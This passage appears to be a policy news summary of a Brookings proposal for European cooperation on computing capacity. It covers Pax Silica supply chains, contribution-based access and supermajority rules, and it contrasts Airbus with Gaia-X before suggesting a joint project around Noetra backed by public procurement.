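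Brookings proposes a smaller start that would leave both routes open. Countries would cooperate with Pax Silica on supply chains while building their own capacity for critical services. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed and lose it if they stopped contributing. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so that no country could dominate or delay the project, and professionals would make the technical decisions.

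Europe has tried strong and weak versions of such cooperation. Airbus, which had a company, a balance sheet and customers who placed binding orders, became a successful aircraft maker. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings suggests that a few governments and manufacturers begin by funding one joint project around Noetra and commit to buying the results. EU public bodies already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share of that would give the project a more dependable income.
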